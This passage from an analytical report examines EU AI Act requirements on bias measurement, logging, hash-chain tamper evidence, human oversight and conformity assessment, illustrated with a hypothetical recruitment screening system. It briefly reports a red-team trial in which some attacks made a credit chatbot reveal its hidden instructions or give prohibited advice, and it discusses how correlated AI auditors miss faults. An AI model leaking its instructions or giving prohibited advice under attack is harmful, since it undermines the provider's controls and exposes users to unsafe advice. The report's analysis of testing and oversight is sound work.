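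The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported. It may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

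### What draft prEN 18283 covers

A European standard could supply the measure of bias that Article 10 lacks. According to CEN, the draft standard prEN 18283 sets out "concepts, measures and requirements for assessment and treatment of bias". It covers bias from both data and design choices, such as the choice of algorithm, so it extends beyond the data sets that Article 10 mentions. The project began in November 2024. A catalogue entry dates the draft November 2026, though this may be a planned date.

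Davenport (2025), who leads the working group, outlined the draft standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft had sections on managing bias, assessing it, and reducing it in raw data and in the labels people attach to data. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading "Measures of bias", so the group was still looking for contributions on measurement in June 2025, two months before the standard was due.

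The group had also decided not to standardise the conditions under which providers may process sensitive data to detect bias. Davenport asked how anyone could standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary". The gap matters because a provider that does not know its applicants' ethnic origin cannot calculate selection rates for each group. Auditors in New York lacked the same data.

The scope of prEN 18283 includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Mittelstadt warns that a provider can make a disparity look intended. A provider whose skin cancer software works badly on dark skin could declare that it is for lighter-skinned patients, or declare a low expected accuracy for everyone else. The maker of a screening system could declare in advance that it expects to find 90% of qualified applicants in Group A and 75% in Group B. The system would then perform as specified, but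 this would not make the disparity lawful, because Article 10 also refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, whatever the provider wants.

### May a standards body decide what is discriminatory?

*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes a dilemma for the committee. If its experts decide for themselves which differences are acceptable, they settle a political question without a mandate from voters. If they wait for companies, campaigners and governments to agree, that agreement may never come.

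There is a reasonable case for letting the committee try. Davis and Schmidt acknowledge that European drafters, unlike those who write international standards, have EU fundamental rights to guide them and do not need worldwide agreement. The Commission has told the drafters to bring in expertise on fundamental rights.

Mittelstadt expects standards bodies to avoid deciding what counts as discrimination. On subjects involving values, they have usually followed an existing consensus in law, as they did with ISO 26000, the standard on social responsibility. A standard on bias would then explain how to measure a disparity but leave open whether it is discriminatory.

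Such a standard could still correct much of what went wrong in New York by specifying the comparison group, requiring disclosure of the tool's version, limiting the use of pooled data and requiring a range of results when applicants' data are missing. The committee could do all this without deciding how much disparity is acceptable. Choosing a measure neutrally is harder, because the system in the two-group example would pass a standard that required only equal error rates but fail one that required only equal selection rates. If the standard required providers to publish all three measures, whoever sets the limit would make the judgement.

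Outsiders would more easily accept the committee's choices if they could see how it made them. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the complainant in the inquiry into AI standards proposed transparency rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, because the public cannot see the committee's agendas or minutes.

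### Statistics before equality bodies and courts

Equality bodies designated under Article 77 of the AI Act can obtain a provider's documentation. If it is insufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to arrange a technical test. If the documentation for the screening system contained only the equal error rates, an equality body could also ask for the selection rates and for evidence of how the provider decided who was qualified. It usually cannot calculate the rates itself because it has neither the system nor the individual decisions. Some bodies also help the organisations they oversee. For example, the *Algorithmic bias risk management methodology* (2025) from Estonia's Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner comes with a workbook for analysing bias step by step.

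EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Mittelstadt expects indirect discrimination to be far more common in AI systems. A claimant does not have to prove intent, and statistics are an obvious way to show the disadvantage.

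The Court of Justice has not adopted a fixed ratio like the American 0.8. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met it, but added that a smaller disparity could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. It left the decision to the national court.

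A claimant from Group B could use the ratio of 0.72 to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. The employer would then have to show that the system served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The employer would probably rely on the equal error rates, and the claimant would ask who had labelled only 500 of Group B's applicants as qualified.

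## Logging, transparency and human oversight

A rejected applicant who suspects a mistake needs a record of what the screening system did. It also helps if the recruiter understood the score and could have corrected it. Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act address these needs by requiring logs, instructions for use and human oversight. These duties mostly concern features, so an inspector can open the log file, find the manual and click the override button. This looks easier than checking accuracy or bias, but it doesn't establish whether the log explains any rejection or whether recruiters ever use the button.

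### What Article 12 requires of a log

Article 12 requires automatic logs that help the provider and deployer identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the description of the system must therefore be kept twenty times as long as the minimum for the record of its operation.

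It is easy to check whether a system has logging. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking record-keeping through controls, such as whether an operational logging system is in place. Checking whether the log is complete requires a test. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a log that lost 9.66% of its entries, without any warning, when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A tester could submit 1,000 applications to the screening system at the same time and count the log entries.

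For most high-risk systems, the Act sets no minimum content for logs. A log with only the date and final score might satisfy Article 12 but be of little use to a rejected job applicant. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes screening as a sequence in which software extracts the text of a CV, converts it into numbers, scores it and draws up a shortlist. If the first step dropped half the CV, the final score would not show it. Mahale finds that none of the purposes in Article 12 requires a record of individual components.

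Even a full record may not show which step was to blame. Mahale simulated a chain of four steps and compared two defensible ways of attributing the outcome. The first attributes it to the step at which it became inevitable, and the second to the step whose own action made the largest difference. The two methods gave different results in 52 of 60 runs.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the AI Act has given people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act's logging duty does not start until 2 December 2027, so for sixteen months an employer may have to explain a decision even though the Act does not require anyone to keep the log that would support the explanation.

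### The exception for remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. For these systems the Act does list minimum log contents, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
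- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An inspector can check each item on the list, but the list covers only input that produced a match. A log can therefore comply with the list without containing anything about the people the system failed to recognise. An auditor could use such a log to investigate false matches but not missed ones.

### What the draft logging standards add

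The committee has split its planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging. DIN published an English edition of the draft in June 2026, and the final standard is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note adds that, for Article 12, this means being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the screening system, a log of version numbers and job categories might be enough for this check, but it would not show why the system rejected a particular nurse.

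An event, in the draft, is a change of state or circumstances. Examples include changes in input, in accuracy, in security status and in data quality. An expected change that fails to happen also counts, such as a nightly accuracy check that did not run. The draft groups the events to log by purpose:

- events that help analyse hazardous situations;
- signs of a potential substantial modification;
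- events for monitoring after sale;
- events that help the deployer monitor operation.

The provider decides which events belong in each group and must keep reassessing the choice.

A table of "traceability levels" then ties the requirements to the kind of harm. If any harm from an identified hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months. This requirement adds to the Act, but its effect depends on the provider's risk analysis. For example, a software company could argue that the harm to a rejected job applicant is reversible because she can apply elsewhere, even if she has missed the only opening in her field that year.

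The draft European standard relies for much of its technical detail on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached its final draft in spring 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (November 2025 version) describes what a log entry can contain: a time, a source, an event type, the data themselves and a severity level. Its triggers for logging include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, signs of bias and interventions by human overseers. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant, and an assessor can dispute that justification more easily than a bare list of logged events. Some provisions are only recommendations, such as the one for a timestamp on each entry.

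### Making changes to a log detectable

The Act does not require tamper-evident logs, in which later changes leave a detectable trace, perhaps because the purposes in Article 12 concern monitoring a product rather than settling disputes. The Commission's request for standards does not require them either.

Other rules are stricter. A draft ETSI standard requires log files to be protected against unauthorised modification. Guidance from EDÖB, Switzerland's data protection commissioner, cites a rule that logs must identify who processed the data and when, and must be kept separate from the system for at least a year. Neither protection necessarily stops an authorised administrator from changing an entry. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the organisation to identify its own log integrity requirements, and mentions checks for tampering only as something logging "can include".

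A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and a small change in the data produces a different value. In a chain, the value for each entry also depends on the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous value and H is the hash function. In a toy example, H multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the applicant's score, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The chain starts at 0. Someone later changes the second applicant's score from 41 to 58.

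| Entry | Original score | Original value | Altered score | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 41 | 71 | 58 | 88 |
| 3 | 75 | 67 | 75 | 85 |

The change alters every value from that point on. If the original values are still in the log, anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch at entry 2. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same value.

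A provider with full control could change the score and replace 71 and 67 with 88 and 85, leaving a consistent chain. It could also delete the third entry, because the first two form a valid chain without it. The memory system for AI agents described in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) therefore stores the chain's length and final value separately. But this copy is on the same machine, so whoever controls the machine could replace both the chain and the copy. If the provider instead sent the employer the length and final value every evening, the employer would have "three entries, 67" on record and could detect either change.

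Tamper-evident logging is older than today's AI. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) traces it to cryptographic time-stamping and to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. The technique therefore appears technically feasible, although frequent hashing and secure storage require extra resources.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true or complete when the system wrote it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives the example of a program that reads only the first part of a long document and calculates a correct hash of that part, which produces an authentic but incomplete record. If the screening system logged a truncated CV, the chain would preserve the truncated version without showing that text was missing.

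### Instructions that readers can use

Article 13 lists what the instructions for use must contain and requires them to be clear and comprehensible to deployers. An inspector can check the contents against the list using the document alone, but has to test the instructions on readers to find out whether they are comprehensible.

| Required content | What an inspector can check | What needs a test with readers |
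|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | They are present and correct | Nothing |
| Accuracy and its metrics | The figures are there and match the test report | Whether recruiters know what "85%" refers to |
| Circumstances that may create risks | The instructions list them | Whether recruiters recognise such a case |
| How to interpret the output | A passage explains it | Whether recruiters interpret a score correctly |
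| Human oversight measures | The instructions describe them | Whether recruiters can carry them out |
| How to collect and interpret logs, where relevant | The instructions describe the mechanism | Whether staff can find and understand one applicant's record |

One recruiter may take a score of 70 to mean that the applicant meets 70% of the requirements, another that she has a 70% chance of being qualified, and a third that she did better than 70% of applicants. A tester could give 30 recruiters the instructions and ask each to choose the correct meaning. If at least 28 answer correctly, the result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that more than 80% of similar recruiters understand the score. The 80% threshold is again an illustration.

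*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that providers that build on another company's closed model may lack the technical information they need to show compliance, and that deployers may then struggle to oversee the system. The draft transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, is not specific to any sector, so tests for recruiters would have to come from elsewhere.

### Two people for a match, one able person for everything else

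The Act's most concrete oversight rule, Article 14(5), bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The log must identify the people involved in the verification, so an inspector can check that there were at least two.

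The benefit of a second person depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm a share p of false matches, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share that both confirm is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 40% and the two reviewers' errors are independent, 16% of false matches get through. With a correlation of 0.5, 28% do, and with perfect correlation the second reviewer catches none of the false matches the first one missed. Two officers who look at the same blurred photograph and the same high-confidence match may well make the same mistake. The names in the log would not show which of these three cases applied.

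The general duty in Article 14 is looser. As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that the article requires a person to be able to override the system but does not require anyone to be present. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority.

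An inspector can test the stop function by pressing the button and checking that no more scores appear. A recruiter's understanding of the system is harder to check, and Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not specify well how much understanding is necessary. They propose an oral examination for researchers at AI companies, taken without AI assistance, with a set depth of understanding for each topic. A shorter version could work for recruiters, but a recruiter who can explain automation bias in the examination may still rely too much on the scores when busy.

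### Do reviewers catch errors?

*EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment on how often experts catch an AI system's errors. The experts reviewed the system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers counted an error as caught if the expert scored their agreement with the AI at 2 or lower. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for errors of two points, 41% for three points and 55% for four.

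Suppose reviewers with these rates check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. They catch 22 errors and miss 28. They also object to 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so only about one objection in five is justified. A manager who saw mostly unfounded objections might discourage recruiters from raising them.

The experts could also revise their own ratings, and did so in 21% of the 312 instances where the AI was wrong and 17% of the 960 where it was right. An expert whose rating was already correct had no reason to change it, so the small difference does not by itself show poor judgement. In recruitment, though, the AI's score may be the starting point, so a wrong score remains if a recruiter doubts it but leaves it unchanged.

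Medical evidence supports the same conclusion. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a torn knee ligament from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the clinicians' own errors, so it is not comparable with the 44% of planted errors that the video experts caught. If the clinicians made few errors overall, the AI may still have helped them.

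Older studies suggest that the problem also affects experienced users. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes work by Skitka and colleagues (1999), who found that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes Stevenson's (2018) research on Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. A single test soon after installation may therefore be a poor guide to oversight a year later.

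### A checkable oversight property

A tester can measure "effective oversight" by planting errors and checking whether people correct them. For the screening system, the property might be that recruiters correct at least 80% of planted, wrongly low scores within five minutes. These figures are illustrative.

| Element | Entry for the screening system |
|---|---|
| System and version | Release 4.2, with its normal review screen and instructions |
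| Conditions of use | Trained recruiters at their usual workload, reviewing office-job applications below the cut-off |
| Quantity | The share of planted errors that recruiters override within five minutes of opening the application |
| Method | 100 applications from qualified people with falsely low scores, mixed with ordinary work and 100 correctly scored unsuitable applications |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 13 planted errors missed, and at most 13 correct scores overridden |
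| Evidence | The applications, scores, overrides and times, in a tamper-evident log |
| Trigger for a new check | A new model or review screen, a heavier workload, or a year since the last test |

Reviewers who miss exactly 20% of errors would meet the first limit about 5% of the time. The second limit, on false alarms, is needed because a recruiter could catch every error by overriding every score. With their false-alarm rate of 10%, the video experts would meet the second limit about 88% of the time, but at their catch rate they would miss about 56 planted errors and clearly fail the first.

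The planted errors should match the size and type of errors that the system actually makes. Otherwise, a provider could make the test easy by giving outstanding applicants a score of zero. Recruiters should know that such tests take place but not which applications belong to them. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people verify more when they feel accountable, so an announced test session could overstate recruiters' everyday performance. The test applications should be fictitious so that no real applicant loses a job because of a planted score.

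The number of recruiters matters as well as the number of errors. If ten recruiters each review ten planted errors, one careless person affects ten results, and the calculation above no longer supports a claim about recruiters in general. The tester could instead test 100 recruiters and count one planted error for each, or limit the claim to a particular team.

A provider can run such a test before sale, but it cannot know whether a customer will give one recruiter 50 applications a day or 500, so the employer would have to repeat the test with its own staff. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. An employer buying the screening system now could write the planted-error test into the purchase contract, with a right to return the software if trained recruiters fail the test.

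## Who checks a system, and what trial assessments found

An employer can check the screening system itself if it writes a planted-error test into its purchase contract. Before the sale, the AI Act relies on a conformity assessment, which is done either by the provider through internal control (Annex VI) or by a notified body (Annex VII). The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces assigns systems to these two procedures as follows:

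| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including recruitment | The provider |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law names, with the AI requirements as part of that assessment |

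If police, immigration authorities, asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The maker of the screening system therefore doesn't have to show it to an outside assessor before selling it. A maker of face recognition software currently needs an outside assessment, because most of the harmonised standards don't exist yet. Once the Commission cites them, that company can apply them and assess itself. If the standards let providers set their own limits, as the draft on risk management does, the company would assess itself against limits it chose, with no outside check.

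The Commission can extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Capacity is a constraint. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Notified bodies that already assess products under Annex I have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

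### What each procedure examines

Under Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. The annex requires no new tests, so the evidence on accuracy is whatever the provider measured earlier. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility" and keeps it for ten years.

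A notified body checks the same things but has more powers. It has full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and given its reasons. A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I product. During that time, the body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again.

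Neither annex sets a limit, but a notified body could reject the provider's reasons for a target of 70%. The provider would then have to give better reasons or go without a certificate. Under internal control, nobody outside the company sees those reasons before it sells the system.

### Fifty-three controls and thirteen tests

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so evidence on how assessments work comes mainly from trials by researchers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* breaks the Act down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification methods. It classifies each method as a control, which checks processes and documents, or a test of how the system behaves.

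| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **53** | **13** |

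Only 13 of the methods, about a fifth, are tests, and none of them covers human oversight. An assessor would confirm that an operator can take control, but would not measure how often operators catch an error. Some of the tests are closer to document checks. For red teaming, for example, the assessor examines "whether adversarial testing is conducted", and a test report could show this regardless of the results. None of the methods specifies a limit.

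Parts of the list also go beyond the high-risk requirements. The researchers took seven of their headings from the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, and one method checks for an independent ethics committee or officer, which Articles 9 to 15 do not require.

The researchers applied the list to software from the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that monitors a vehicle's internal network for cyberattacks. The case covers every requirement except societal and environmental well-being. Some entries report finished work, such as tests under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks. Others are instructions, such as "provide detection rate, latency under high traffic". The paper gives neither a detection rate nor a verdict, so the case shows that the list can organise the evidence for a real system, but not whether that system would pass. Vehicles are an odd choice for a trial of the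 Act, because they fall under Section B of Annex I, so the Act's requirements apply to them only through vehicle laws.

### A self-certified emotion recognition system

Autischer and colleagues were able to repair the system they assessed, which recognises facial expressions for an art installation where the viewer's emotions change the course of a film. They used an audit catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, whose questions cover six dimensions of trustworthiness. They examined two, reliability and fairness, and did not have time for others that they had also rated as medium risk.

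They started from a reconstruction of the installation's original model. It chose correctly among four emotions 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four equally likely. An earlier assessment, which relied on the documentation, had missed this. A provider that follows Annex VI by reading its own documentation could miss such a fault too.

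The researchers then built a larger model, added training images and labelled the people in them by sex, race and age group. Other software estimated these labels for at least some of the images, so its mistakes affect the results for each group. The new model reached 68.19%, above the minimum of 60%, and the researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria on both dimensions.

The model passed the assessment although it was right for only 45.61% of people aged 70 or over. It would have failed under a rule requiring at least 60% for every age group. The researchers could not find more training images of people aged 70 or over, and considered older people a secondary audience for the installation. They would require a fix before the model was put to other uses. The model scored 54.89% on blurred images, which they accepted because the installation can control image quality. They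 also called a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups acceptable, without stating the largest gap they would have allowed.

The model's average confidence rose to 78.7%, which the researchers count as an improvement. But if that average covers all predictions, it is now about ten percentage points higher than the model's accuracy.

Autischer and colleagues make clear that they judged their own system and that the catalogue does not replace the legal procedure. In fact, this provider could not use internal control at present. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics in Annex III, so without the missing standards it needs a notified body. (The paper's deadline of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems is also out of date.)

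### Forty-three automatic checks

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into 43 pass-or-fail criteria that software can check before each release and during use. The criteria cover robustness (nine), risk (eight), data (seven), human oversight (seven), logging (seven) and the system's output (five).

They tried the criteria on two deployed systems. One was a chatbot for regulated advice, which they classed as high-risk because of its role in assessing creditworthiness. It answered 12,000 queries a day from 84,000 documents. The other, which is not high-risk, wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day. Lawyers and engineers had audited both by hand and found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the text generator. Automatic checks against the criteria found all twelve. For the chatbot, this method took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those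 18 hours reviewing the failures.

Finding all twelve problems is limited evidence that the criteria catch nearly every problem. If the problems are independent, a method that finds only 78% of them would still find all twelve one time in twenty. Paul and Nandy do not report how often the criteria wrongly flag systems without problems, and two systems would be too few to tell. Like Autischer and colleagues, they give the old start date of August 2026.

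A criterion can be ambiguous even when software checks it automatically. In one finding, the chatbot's owner reviewed 50 answers a day, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. If detecting the drop means seeing at least one bad answer on a day when 5% are bad, reviewing 50 answers works 92% of the time, and 59 would be enough for 95%. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, whatever that share is, the owner needs to review about 370.

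#### Deriving a robustness limit

Paul and Nandy calculate a robustness limit for each system:

limit = max(floor, baseline − d)

The baseline is the share of attacks that the system withstands according to the provider's technical documentation. The provider also declares d, the largest drop from the baseline it will tolerate. The floor comes from the state of the art, for example a published benchmark.

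Suppose a provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of three points and cites a benchmark with a floor of 90%. Its limit is 92%. If a competitor claims only 85%, tolerates the same drop and cites an easier benchmark with a floor of 80%, its limit is 82%, so its product can be worse than the first and still pass.

The software records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute each of them. This is clearly better than a test plan that states "92%" without explanation, though Paul and Nandy write that the method makes the subjectivity auditable without eliminating it. The provider still declares the baseline and the tolerance and selects the source for the floor, so it can choose a limit it knows it can meet unless somebody else fixes the floor.

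Of the 200 attacks in the trial, 23% got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy count both results as failures but do not publish the limit that the chatbot did not meet.

#### Measuring bias in generated text

Since a chatbot's advice contains no yes-or-no decision, Paul and Nandy measure eight features of each answer instead:

- how positive the recommendation is;
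- whether it stresses caution or opportunity;
- how much it hedges;
- how forcefully it recommends something;
- how difficult the language is;
- how many claims it makes per 100 tokens (words or parts of words);
- how often it adds disclaimers or refuses;
- how many specific figures it offers.

The tester sends the same request many times and changes only one detail about the person, such as age band, income bracket, region or gender. A statistical test then compares each of eight features of the responses across the groups, with a correction for running eight tests at once. The system passes if no feature differs significantly. In 500 queries to the chatbot, three features differed significantly, most strongly the balance of caution and opportunity and the force of the recommendation.

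Under the pass rule, a small test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the chatbot adds a disclaimer to 50% of its answers to women and 40% of its answers to men. With 50 answers for each group, this gap is not statistically significant and the system passes. With 1,000 answers for each group, it clearly fails. A provider therefore improves its chances of passing by testing less, whereas the sample-size rule for the screening system made passing harder with a small test. To fix this, the declared limit would have to be the largest permitted difference, and the provider would have to test enough answers to show that the system does not exceed it.

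Some differences between groups are justified. For example, a person with a low income may need more cautious advice about a loan. A significant difference by income is therefore a reason to investigate, while a significant difference by gender is much harder to defend.

### Missing limits in company questionnaires

Companies often begin an assessment with a questionnaire about their own practices. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that reads the answers and identifies what is missing. One type of gap it identifies is "threshold underspecification", in which a company measures its system's performance but sets no absolute threshold for passing, for example when the target is "better than baseline".

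A compliance specialist and an engineer first labelled 41 answers about nine AI systems and found 37 gaps. Three of the systems lacked a proper threshold. Nine systems are not a representative sample, so the share among companies in general could be quite different. Still, the case shows that companies that measure accuracy do not always decide what result they need, so the missing limits are not only a problem of legal drafting.

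The software's published scores correspond to finding 32 of the 37 gaps and raising eight false alarms. It checks what a company wrote and does not test the AI system. It would flag a screening system with no declared limit on wrongful rejections, but declaring a limit of either 2% or 20% would close that gap.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Paul and Nandy open their paper with a high-risk chatbot that passed its assessment. Three weeks later, its owner rebuilds the index of documents it draws answers from, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. They write that the rebuild requires no new assessment because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and so is not a substantial modification.

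The Act's definition does not support that reasoning, because it refers to a change to an AI system and does not mention weights. The document index is part of the system even though it is not part of the model. A change after sale is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

The purpose stays the same here, so the answer depends on whether the change affects compliance and whether it was planned. Compliance is clearly affected if the instructions for use declare an error rate of 4%, because that figure is now wrong, or if the provider's own limit was 5%. If the limit was 10% and the new rate doesn't contradict any declared figure, the provider could argue that nothing relevant has changed.

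It is harder to judge whether a change was planned. A provider that updates its documents every week could say that it foresaw every rebuild in the initial assessment, but it did not plan for the jump to 9%. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts only "changes to the high-risk AI system and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and documented. It is debatable whether a new index counts as learning, but the wording suggests that a provider must plan for an update's effect as well as the update itself. On the facts that Paul and Nandy give, a new assessment is therefore probably necessary, unless the provider had set a limit generous enough to allow the jump.

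Even without a new assessment, the provider may not ignore the 9%. It has to monitor the system after sale to identify any need for immediate corrective action, and its technical documentation must describe how it will evaluate performance in use. It must also continue the risk management process throughout the system's life. If the provider overlooks a doubling of the error rate, the cause is more likely a breach of these duties than a gap in the law. The weak point is that the provider itself decides how often to measure and at what level to act.

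The assessment route determines who judges a change to a system. A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. A credit chatbot comes under internal control, so its provider alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

#### Setting a trigger

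In Paul and Nandy's trial, three rebuilds of the chatbot's index over six weeks raised its error rate on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%, which is more than chance would plausibly explain. Nobody had reassessed the system, and their opening example had much the same problem.

One remedy for undetected changes to a document collection is to compare its hash with the one on record and require a new evaluation whenever the two differ. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes a register of web pages in which 298 pages had changed, 294 of them without any change in length, so a check of file sizes would have missed nearly all of them.

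A hash changes even when someone only corrects a comma, so an owner who updates documents daily would get an alarm every day. It is better to use a changed hash as a signal to repeat the 500 questions, and to raise the alarm only if the number of wrong answers reaches a set limit. If the normal error rate is 4%, the provider should expect about 20 wrong answers. An alarm set at 30 would go off by chance in about 2% of checks, or roughly once a year with weekly rebuilds. If the error rate rose to 9%, the alarm would go off in more than 99% of checks. A provider could write this rule into its technical documentation before the first sale.

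In Paul and Nandy's approach, a new prompt template or a small addition to the trained model also triggers a new evaluation, and a newly discovered capability triggers a full conformity assessment. They note that ETSI has published a framework for continuous assessment, but that it is not a harmonised standard and defines no triggers for language models.

### Independence and access

The value of a finding also depends on who made it. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design or market high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. The provider still chooses the body, so a strict one could lose business to a lenient one. The Act makes it a little harder for providers to seek out a lenient body by requiring them to declare that they have not made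 the same application to another body, and by requiring notified bodies to inform each other of the certificates they refuse.

*Who Audits Whom* proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence would withstand tampering. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but gets 0 overall if it uses the provider's own AI model to check records that the system wrote about itself.

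Under these rules, a second team inside the software company scores 1 for both control and evidence if it relies on the company's logs. A notified body that the company selects and pays scores 2 for control, but also 1 for evidence if it uses the same logs. Both audits get an overall grade of 1 because the lowest grade counts. This undervalues the notified body, which has less reason to hide a bad result. The paper concedes that taking the minimum assumes that a 1 on one scale is as bad as a 1 on another. It also recommends that auditors publish the three separate grades, which are more informative. Tamper-evident logs would raise the evidence grade for either auditor.

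The scale for shared technology becomes important when AI systems do the auditing. A language model that checks the screening system's decisions may misread the same unusual CV if both products use the same underlying model. If n auditors make errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. *Who Audits Whom* cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two, which implies a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.3. The study concerned judges of generated text, so the figure for audits may differ.

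The paper also calculates that an internal audit with an AI auditor from the same model family would catch and report only 5.9% of the faults that the audited system missed and its records could reveal. The figure is based on assumptions rather than observations. One assumption is that 90% of the auditor's misses have a cause that it shares with the audited system.

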